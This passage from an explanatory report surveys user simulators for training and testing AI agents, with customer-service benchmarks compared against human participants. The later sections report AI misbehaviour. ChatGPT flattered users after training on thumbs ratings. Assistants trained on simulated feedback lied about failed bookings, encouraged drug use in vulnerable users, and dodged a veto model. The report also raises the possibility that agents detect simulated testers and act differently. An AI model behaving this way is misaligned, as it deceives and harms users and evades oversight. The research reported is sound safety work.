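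Distribution shift affects the simulator as well as the assistant. A data-fitted user has learned how people responded to particular versions of ChatGPT, and the assistant in training may write replies unlike any in the records. The simulator may then respond unrealistically, and the assistant may learn to exploit this. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained this way might not learn strategies whose benefits appear only after more turns. They also suggest collecting new human conversations from time to time and retraining the simulator on them.

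### Rewarding a simulator for passing as human

Training on records treats the message a person sent as the only right answer, although the same person could have written many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for any message that could pass as the person's own. A language model judge sees the person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, the real message and the simulated one. It gives a score s from 1 (the first is surely the real one) to 7 (the simulated one surely is), and

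reward = (smaller of s and 5, minus 1) / 6

If the judge cannot tell the simulated message from the real one, s is 4 and the reward is 0.5. The reward stops rising at s = 5, because a simulated message that seems much more human than a real one has probably exploited a weakness of the judge. Wang and colleagues had seen this in early trials.

To test the result, they asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. The table shows how often participants picked the simulated one.

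| Simulator trained by | Chat | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded messages | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real message | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as human | 57% | 50% |

A perfect simulator would score 50%. On chat, the simulator trained by imitation had already reached this level. The one trained with the new reward scored higher, so its messages matched people's idea of a human message better than real messages did. This could be a milder form of the problem that the limit on the reward is meant to prevent. The test also covers only one message at a time, and a simulated user whose messages are each plausible may still behave unlike a person over a whole conversation.

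In *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained a user simulator on 160,000 sessions with a mental health chatbot. A second network, the discriminator, read the entire conversation and learned to tell real sessions from simulated ones, updating its estimate after every user message. Where a message changed the estimate most, the simulator wrote eight alternatives and learned to prefer the most convincing over the least convincing. They trained a new discriminator for each round so that the simulator could not keep exploiting the same weakness. After three rounds, the discriminator did little better than guessing.

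Neither project trained an assistant with its simulator, so it is unknown whether passing as human makes a simulator better for training assistants. Suh and colleagues compared each simulator's realism on nine measures with the quality of the assistants it produced. Simulators tended to produce better assistants when they were closer to real users in what their messages meant, how long the messages were and when they stopped. Matching people's word length or capitalisation made no apparent difference.

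### Difficult users as a training environment

In October 2026, Phan, Huynh and colleagues, in *MIMESIS*, built a simulator specifically for training agents, which are assistants that can also use tools. The simulator first trained on 62 collections of conversations to predict people's messages. It then trained on 2,155 conversations whose users had written down why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. From these, it learned to write a thought that the agent does not see before writing each message.

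Phan and colleagues also had a language model search these conversations for ways in which users make an assistant's work harder. It arrived at 13:

| Behaviour | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Judges the answer by a standard they never stated |
| Moving goalposts | Adds or tightens requirements after the assistant has made progress |
| Not clarifying | Answers a clarifying question partly or not at all |
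| Persistence | Keeps asking for something after learning it is not possible |
| Blame | Leaves out information, then faults the assistant for not guessing it |
| Switching | Moves to another task before finishing the first |
| Stacking constraints | Adds restrictions that rule out the proposed solution |
| False premise | Presents something unsupported or untrue as established |
| Impatience | Expresses urgency or displeasure without saying what is wrong |
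| Abandonment | Drops a request before it is resolved |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| Overloading | Packs many demands into one message |
| Belittling | Uses insulting or entitled language |

Hidden criteria were by far the most common, at about 41% of cases. Both hidden criteria and moving goalposts differ from the clearly stated, fixed goals of most scripted users.

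The simulator practised these behaviours by reinforcement learning in customer-service scenarios. Each conversation had one assigned behaviour, except for a third that had none. A language model scored whether the behaviour appeared (e), whether it came at a suitable time (p), how natural it was (n) and whether the user kept to the facts of the scenario (c):

reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The simulator got half the reward if it described the behaviour instead of acting it out. Because facts had only a small weight, a simulated user could ignore the scenario and still earn 90% of the maximum. MIMESIS is partly data-fitted, because the behaviours come from records of real people, and partly scripted, because the designers decided how often to practise them and what counts as doing them well.

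Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with MIMESIS and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user, using the same algorithm. They tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered. Five were general language models and four were purpose-built simulators. The table shows the average scores with four of the simulated users and the mean across all nine.

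| Simulated user in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Ditto-8B (purpose-built) | 27.6 | 29.8 | 32.1 |
| Mean of all nine | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine test partners. As in Suh and colleagues' table, training with the more realistic user helped even when the test partner was a prompted general model.

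The coaching in the last column uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a language model reads the simulated user's thought and next message and writes a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. A copy of the agent then reads the note and estimates how likely each word of the original reply is. Words that the note makes more likely get more weight in training, so the agent learns which parts of its reply to keep, which it could not learn from a score for the whole task. The agent does not see the notes or the thoughts when deployed.

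All of the agents were tested only with simulated users. Phan and colleagues also did not train an agent with a version of MIMESIS that lacked the 13 behaviours, so the gain could come from the human conversations alone. The consistency across nine test users is encouraging, because in Suh and colleagues' experiment the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulators was also the one people preferred. But another assistant in that experiment improved greatly in simulation, and people found it no better than the untrained one, so real users may not notice a gain of three or five points here.

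## Customer-service tests with simulated customers and with people

Developers usually test agents with simulated users only, as Phan and colleagues did. Customer service is an exception, because in 2026 two research groups replaced the simulated customer in a standard test of customer-service agents with people and compared the results.

### A customer with a written task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) introduced a customer-service test of the same name, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer and follows a written instruction that the agent being tested can't see. The agent has a policy document with the company's rules, and tools for looking up and changing database records.

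In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more, but she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent should therefore return the bottle for $54.04 and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

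When the customer ends the conversation, a program computes

score = (1 if the database is in the correct final state, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave the required information, otherwise 0)

It checks the information by searching the agent's messages for the two amounts. No language model has to judge anything, and the wording of the conversation doesn't matter. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass despite behaving incorrectly, for example by returning the bottle before the customer has confirmed.

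This scoring requires exactly one correct final state, so all of the customer's preferences have to be fixed in advance. If an instruction didn't mention how to pay, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions until they found no such ambiguities.

Since the same customer can come back with the same problem, the test can also measure reliability. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that it would succeed k times out of k is

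(number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, this is 15 / 28, or about 54%. In the original experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task all eight times was about 25%.

### People in the customer's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Participants read the same instructions as the simulated customers, talked to an agent built on GPT-5.2, and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers then ran the same agent with each of 31 language models playing the customer.

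The simulated customers differed from people in four kinds of behaviour. The examples compare a participant with GPT-4o on the same task.

| Behaviour | Participant | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | "Daiki Johnson 80273" | "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." |
| Giving information | Gives details of a return only when asked, and takes eight turns | Volunteers that it has no order number, and finishes in three turns |
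| Expressing doubt | Asks once whether an exchange for a red luggage set is possible | Keeps adding doubts, such as "maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today!" |
| Reacting to errors | Repeats "Wrong reservation" | Apologises, asks for help finding the right booking, and moves on to another request |

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Messages of fewer than three words made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and when something went wrong, it was more likely to try another approach than to complain.

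A customer like this makes the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

Part of that gap may come from asking people to play a role. A participant could forget one of a stranger's wishes, as the telephone callers forgot to ask for a postcode, while Mei Davis herself would know that she wanted the cheaper option. On the other hand, the researchers discarded conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had not played the customer well enough. In a check of 51 conversations, this filter rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had considered acceptable. If it tended to remove the least cooperative people, the remaining participants would resemble simulated customers more than the public does.

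### The User-Sim Index

The Carnegie Mellon researchers combined their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. For each habit, such as politeness, let M be the simulator's rate and H the human rate. Then

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, for politeness and about 7 for its rate of very short messages. Each of the four kinds of behaviour gets the average score of its habits. A fifth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and a sixth measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people. The index is the average of all six scores.

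| Customer | Style | Information | Doubt | Errors | Ratings | Success rates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |

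The first row compares the groups of participants with each other, so it is a realistic upper limit. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Most models were weakest on style. Outside the GPT series, models that people rate highly as assistants were not reliably better at playing customers.

The index compares averages, which can hide differences between individuals. A model whose simulated customers were each polite in 15% of their messages would get a perfect score for politeness, even though some people are always polite and others never are.

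### Ratings, database checks and customers' opinions

GPT-5.1 also used the questionnaire to rate the same conversations as the participants. On a three-point scale for how human-like the agent seemed, its ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than the participants' ratings, a gap of more than half the range. On a five-point scale for whether the customer would use the agent again, they averaged 0.83 points higher. It was slightly stricter than people only about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who relied on its ratings would see little reason to make the agent more pleasant to deal with.

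The results of the database check were only weakly associated with participants' judgments of success. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.168. Participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were almost the same whether a conversation passed or failed.

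This disagreement doesn't show that the check is wrong, because customers may not notice that the agent has refunded the wrong card. Callers in the 2011 telephone experiment approved more than half of the calls in which the system had left something out. But the check isn't fully reliable either, since later audits found mistakes in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench. In any case, the check measures whether the order is right, not whether the conversation was tiresome, which only the customer can say.

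### Errors that cancel out in an average

A simulator can produce the right overall success rate and still be wrong about most tasks. Both research groups therefore used a calibration error, which groups the tasks by difficulty and compares success rates within each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success with simulated customers − success with people|

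Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, applied this to 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how many of five simulated runs succeeded. The table shows the two levels with the largest errors for participants in the United States.

| Simulated runs that succeeded | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Difference |
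|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

If the two levels count equally, the calibration error is 0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 21.0 = 25.9 points. The average success rates differ by only 4.9 points, at 30% in simulation and 34.9% with people, because the simulator underestimated success at the first level and overestimated it at the second. Over all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1 points, although overall success was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with people.

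The method exaggerates the error at the extremes. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the lowest level with a simulated success rate of 0%. The agent would probably do better in further runs, even with the same simulated customer. The Carnegie Mellon researchers reduced this problem by grouping tasks by the agent's average success with all the simulators.

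That flaw cannot explain differences between groups of people, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated runs. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each person did four tasks.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
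| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of the standard dialect, and the simulated customer predicted its performance with AAVE speakers less accurately. The difference in success remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rate was 52.1% for speakers of the standard dialect and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though there were only 22 AAVE speakers in this age group. Success did not differ significantly between countries. All the speakers of the standard dialect were White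 and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who had caused the failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone caused 40.0%. With people, the agent caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and miss how often it fails to cope with a customer who misunderstands or leaves something out. Here too, the people were playing the role of customers, which probably led to some errors that real customers would not make.

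Results also depend on which model plays the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator between tests of two agent versions could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

Changing the prompt does not reliably reduce the calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be polite only occasionally, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. The error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6.

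### Newer models and purpose-built simulators

Using better language models to simulate customers has not made test results match those with people. In October 2026, Phan and colleagues reported that one agent succeeded in 63.6% of its τ-bench conversations with people, but in 82.4–84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. With two small models that had not been trained as simulators, the agent's success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. With every simulator trained for the purpose, the rate was within 10.3 points of the human result.

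The comparison with people may be flawed. Phan and colleagues describe the agent as GPT-5.5, but its success rate with people, 63.6%, is identical to the one in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, where the agent was GPT-5.2. If they reused the earlier conversations, some of the 19-to-21-point gap could reflect a better agent rather than easier customers. A perfectly realistic simulator would then produce a success rate above 63.6%, and a simulator that matched 63.6% would be too difficult. The comparisons between simulators would still be valid, because all of them faced the same agent.

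UserLM's low index seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' chat experiments, where a simulated user fitted to real conversations trained a better assistant than a prompted model did. One reason may be that UserLM learned to chat from vague summaries of what someone wanted, while a τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, order numbers and second choices. As a customer, UserLM put almost twice as many identifiers into each message as people did, rarely expressed doubt, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute the results of such specialised models to weak instruction-following. Suh and colleagues' simulated users had only a short intent to follow and started from a real person's opening message.

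Results from later simulators suggest that fitting to human data was not itself the problem. Phan and colleagues computed the index without its ratings component, and on this version people score 91.8. Two simulators trained on human conversations, Osim-8B and their own MIMESIS-9B, scored 80.4 and 80.2, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 76.7. Another purpose-built simulator, Ditto-8B, scored 70.8, so training on human data doesn't guarantee a realistic simulated customer.

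A simulated customer can also be useful for training without being accurate enough for testing. Varied behaviour helps in training, as the telephone experiments suggested, even if some kinds of behaviour are more or less common than they are among real customers. A test meant to predict a success rate needs those proportions to be right.

### Testing the tests of simulators

SimulatorArena, a benchmark that Yao Dou and colleagues published in 2025, evaluates user simulators with 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on mathematics or writing. It measures how similar a simulator's writing and manner are to the real user's, whether a judge can tell the two apart, and whether simulated users and people agree about which assistants are better. Simulators that received a profile of the user reached a correlation of about 0.70 with people's judgements of assistants.

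These criteria can give different results. When Phan and colleagues ran parts of SimulatorArena, Claude Opus 5 scored about 3.9 out of 5 for similarity in both writing and manner. But a judge asked to pick out the simulated conversations had an accuracy 42 points away from the 50% expected from guessing, so they were still easy to tell from real ones.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues examined whether tests of user simulators can detect a faulty simulator. They started from records of people working with agents on web apps, games, designs and similar projects. They wrote a profile of the user from each record and had a language model with that profile repeat the session with a new agent. They then ran the session again with a deliberately faulty simulator, which a sound test should score lower than the original.

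| Planted fault | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses the errors of one particular agent |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stays critical even when the work meets the requirements |
| Approving broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Stopping early | Leaves before checking the work and asking for corrections |
| Front-loading | States at the start what the real user revealed gradually |
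| Different goal | Pursues a plausible but different project |
| Missing constraints | Drops the real user's firm requirements |
| Different manner | Writes in a contrasting style |
| Debugging | Diagnoses faults and suggests fixes for the agent |
| Different language | Changes language after the first message |

Zhou and colleagues counted a fault as detected if any measure in a set gave the faulty version a reliably lower score. The measures from SimulatorArena and from SWE-Together, which replays programmers' sessions, each detected six of the ten faults. Those from the simulation toolkit VISTA detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. No existing set detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranking. VISTA's measures tended to give higher scores to simulated users who approved broken work, so a developer who used them to select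 simulations would have kept the faulty ones.

The zero for the User-Sim Index is less serious than it looks. The index was meant for any interactive test but had been tried only on customer service, where nobody has to inspect a web app. It also compares whole populations, so it cannot detect when one user pursues the wrong goal.

Zhou and colleagues' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed the measures and chosen the faults themselves. They also counted a fault as detected if any one measure reacted, which favours a large set of measures. Even when the measures detected a fault, their scores were not always useful for selecting simulations. The measures of overall behaviour failed to pick out groups of simulated users who stopped early, because the normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so stopping early made them look more realistic.

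Some of the faults also depend on the assumption that a person's goal is fixed. In one record, a beginner asked for help starting a YouTube channel and picked alternate history from the agent's suggestions. In a replay with no planted fault, the simulated user chose internet mysteries instead. The replay got full marks on one measure from VISTA and one from SWE-Together, while Zhou and colleagues' judge classified it as a major change of goal. But the real user had no topic in mind at the start and might also have chosen differently if another agent had suggested other ideas.

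Zhou and colleagues then used their measures to compare six simulators on 351 sessions, and the table shows four of these simulators. The first column of scores measures how closely each simulator's ranking of nine agents matched a ranking based on real users' reactions. The second measures how closely its overall behaviour matched that of real users, and the third measures whether each simulated user kept the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

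| Simulator | Ranking agents | Overall behaviour | Individual users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a user profile | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Method from τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena's method was less realistic than Claude Sonnet 5 with a profile, but it put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for Claude. MIMESIS came last of the six, although it had closely matched people's success rate in customer service. It received only a goal and the agent's messages, which is a disadvantage when the user has to judge a finished product.

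### What simulated users can still do

The Carnegie Mellon researchers still consider simulated customers valuable for quick and repeatable development. Testing a second agent with people would take another 495 conversations, and the new participants would differ from the first ones. Measuring reliability as Yao and colleagues did would be even harder, because people remember their earlier attempts.

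Many decisions also need only a ranking. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) used a simulated user to rank twelve conversational search systems and compared its ranking with rankings based on human assessors' judgements. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. On test collections from three years, τ was 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91. The researchers had assembled systems of widely varying quality, which makes ranking easier. Among the six closest competitors in the first year, τ fell to 0.33, too low to distinguish from chance.

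The agreement came from the simulator's judgments of search results, and it held when Zerhoudi and colleagues removed the simulated user's personality and background. The prompted simulator was much less reliable at conversing with the search system. It wrote 37.5 words per message where real users wrote 12.8, and its fuller requests gave the system more information. In turns where real users' messages had found nothing relevant, the simulator's found something relevant 57% of the time. A team could therefore rank its systems correctly with this simulator and still release one that works poorly for real users.

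Fine-tuning a small model on real users' messages removed the detectable part of this bias. It also stopped a classifier from telling simulated messages from real ones. Given one of each, the classifier had picked out the simulated message at least 85% of the time with every prompt the researchers tried, but after fine-tuning it did so only 45% of the time, no better than guessing. If a simple classifier can recognise a user simulated by prompting alone, a capable agent may be able to as well, and it could then behave differently in tests from how it behaves with customers.

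## Assistants optimised for their users' own ratings

Developers can avoid the mismatch between simulated and real customers by training an assistant on its users' reactions. Chat services already collect these at almost no cost, mostly as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But an assistant can earn good ratings by pleasing people without helping them, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that did so.

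### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling people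 what they want to hear) in check. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A new signal doesn't need much weight to change behaviour. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.58 to 0.56. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.57, and training then makes flattery more likely in cases with similar scores.

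OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But that test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were much the same standard as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in that signal. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

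OpenAI now treats problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, try some models on volunteers first and announce even subtle updates. Its list of changes does not include no longer training on users' ratings.

### Heart reactions at Meta

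OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements, so readers cannot tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that varied only the weight given to user feedback.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these hearts. They combined it with two others trained on paid annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the predicted hearts a different weight in each, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

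| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People therefore gave more hearts to the versions trained on them. The 28% increase is clear, but the 9.7% increase is only just statistically significant, and the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one person may have sent several. Han and colleagues summarise the result as an increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version that received the most hearts, and the safety score fell in both trained versions.

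The goodbyes are an example of overoptimising for a signal from real users. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, and in some conversations the most heavily optimised version did so in reply after reply. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

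The heart predictor had seemed reliable before this. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but none of those models had been trained on its score. Han and colleagues also found the predictor poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

Hearts have some connection with longer-term satisfaction. New users had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week when the share of replies they gave hearts to on their first day was ten percentage points higher. This is only a correlation, and the A/B test measured hearts, not whether users of the trained versions came back. The gains were largest in role play, relationship support and companionship, so the signal came disproportionately from emotional conversations and would be of little use for judging, for example, help with a tax form.

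### Simulated users who reward harm

An unnecessary goodbye does little damage. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated what the same kind of training produces when some users reward harmful behaviour. Running this experiment on people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so all of their users were language models. The training worked as follows:

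1. The assistant, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, replies to simulated users in situations drawn from a stock of about 128,000.
2. A language model rates the conversation from the user's point of view.
3. Conversations with especially good ratings count as thumbs-up and those with especially bad ratings as thumbs-down. Training makes replies like the first kind more likely and replies like the second kind less likely.
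4. The updated assistant talks to more simulated users, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising.

| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | News that the booking had worked, when the booking tool had failed out of their sight | To claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
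| Advice | Conversations in which they tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more of them tried it |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant had already received safety training and behaved well at first, except in some conversations in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

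Not everyone in therapy would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a minority could be exploited. The background text described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the text did not call those users gullible, as long as something in it distinguished them.

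A hypothetical example shows why a small group is enough. Suppose most users rate sound advice 0.8 and encouragement 0, while the exploitable 2% rate sound advice 0.2 and encouragement 1.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.020 |
| Encouragement for the exploitable users only | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804 |

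The targeted policy scores best no matter how small the group is, as long as the assistant can recognise its members. A developer who tracks the average score would see a slight improvement, and someone who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones.

As the first of two safeguards, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the assistant's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. However, those tests were poor at detecting harmful assistants. Many scored about the same as the original model, and with 2% of users exploitable there was no difference in scores.

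The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations and remove them before training. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, the veto model detected most of the harmful replies, but the assistant still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which the veto model detected less reliably.

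The researchers also had one of the trained assistants write private reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, the assistant nearly always argued that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. The reasoning itself had never been rewarded, so the distortion in its justifications was a side effect of training.

### What the simulated users can show about real ones

These results are strong evidence that ordinary training on ratings teaches an assistant to find and exploit users who reward harmful replies, if it can tell who they are. Two obvious safeguards don't reliably prevent this.

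The experiment cannot show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call the advice setting unrealistic because its simulated users had a good experience whenever they chose the harmful option. They argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of people to give ratings of this kind. That is plausible, particularly because few people rate anything. If 2% of users rate ten times as often as the others, they supply about 17% of the ratings. But real people may also complain, tell their families or stop using the service after bad advice, which these simulated users could not do.

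Evidence from real people is milder. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on annotators' judgements learned to mislead human annotators about facts and computer code. The GPT-4o update came five months after their paper and fits its prediction that ratings encourage agreement with the user. OpenAI did not report that the model treated a vulnerable minority differently, but it also did not describe a test that would have detected this.

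### When an assistant can change what people want

Most of the simulated users in the therapy setting already wanted something harmful. In the advice setting, users were undecided, and the assistant influenced what they chose and therefore how they felt about it afterwards. The assistant had already influenced these users by the time they rated the conversation. This matters only if users' preferences can change, in which case "satisfy the user's preferences" has several meanings.

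*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes the ambiguity precise. Let θ stand for a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let R_θ be the reward that someone in that state would assign to an action. An assistant should then maximise

R_θ(first action) + R_θ(second action) + … + R_θ(last action)

but the formula does not specify whether θ is the person's state at the start, at the end or at the moment of each action.

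In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially doesn't want to see them. He values each one at −100 and being left alone at 0. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who values each further one at +100. The table compares the choices over three steps.

| Whose preferences count | Show him theories every time | Leave him alone | Recommended action |
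|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show him theories |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Show him theories |

Under two of the readings, the recommended action is to turn Bob into someone he did not want to be, and the converted Bob would be truly satisfied. The paper compares systems that maximise clicks over time to the second reading. It compares standard RLHF to the third, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

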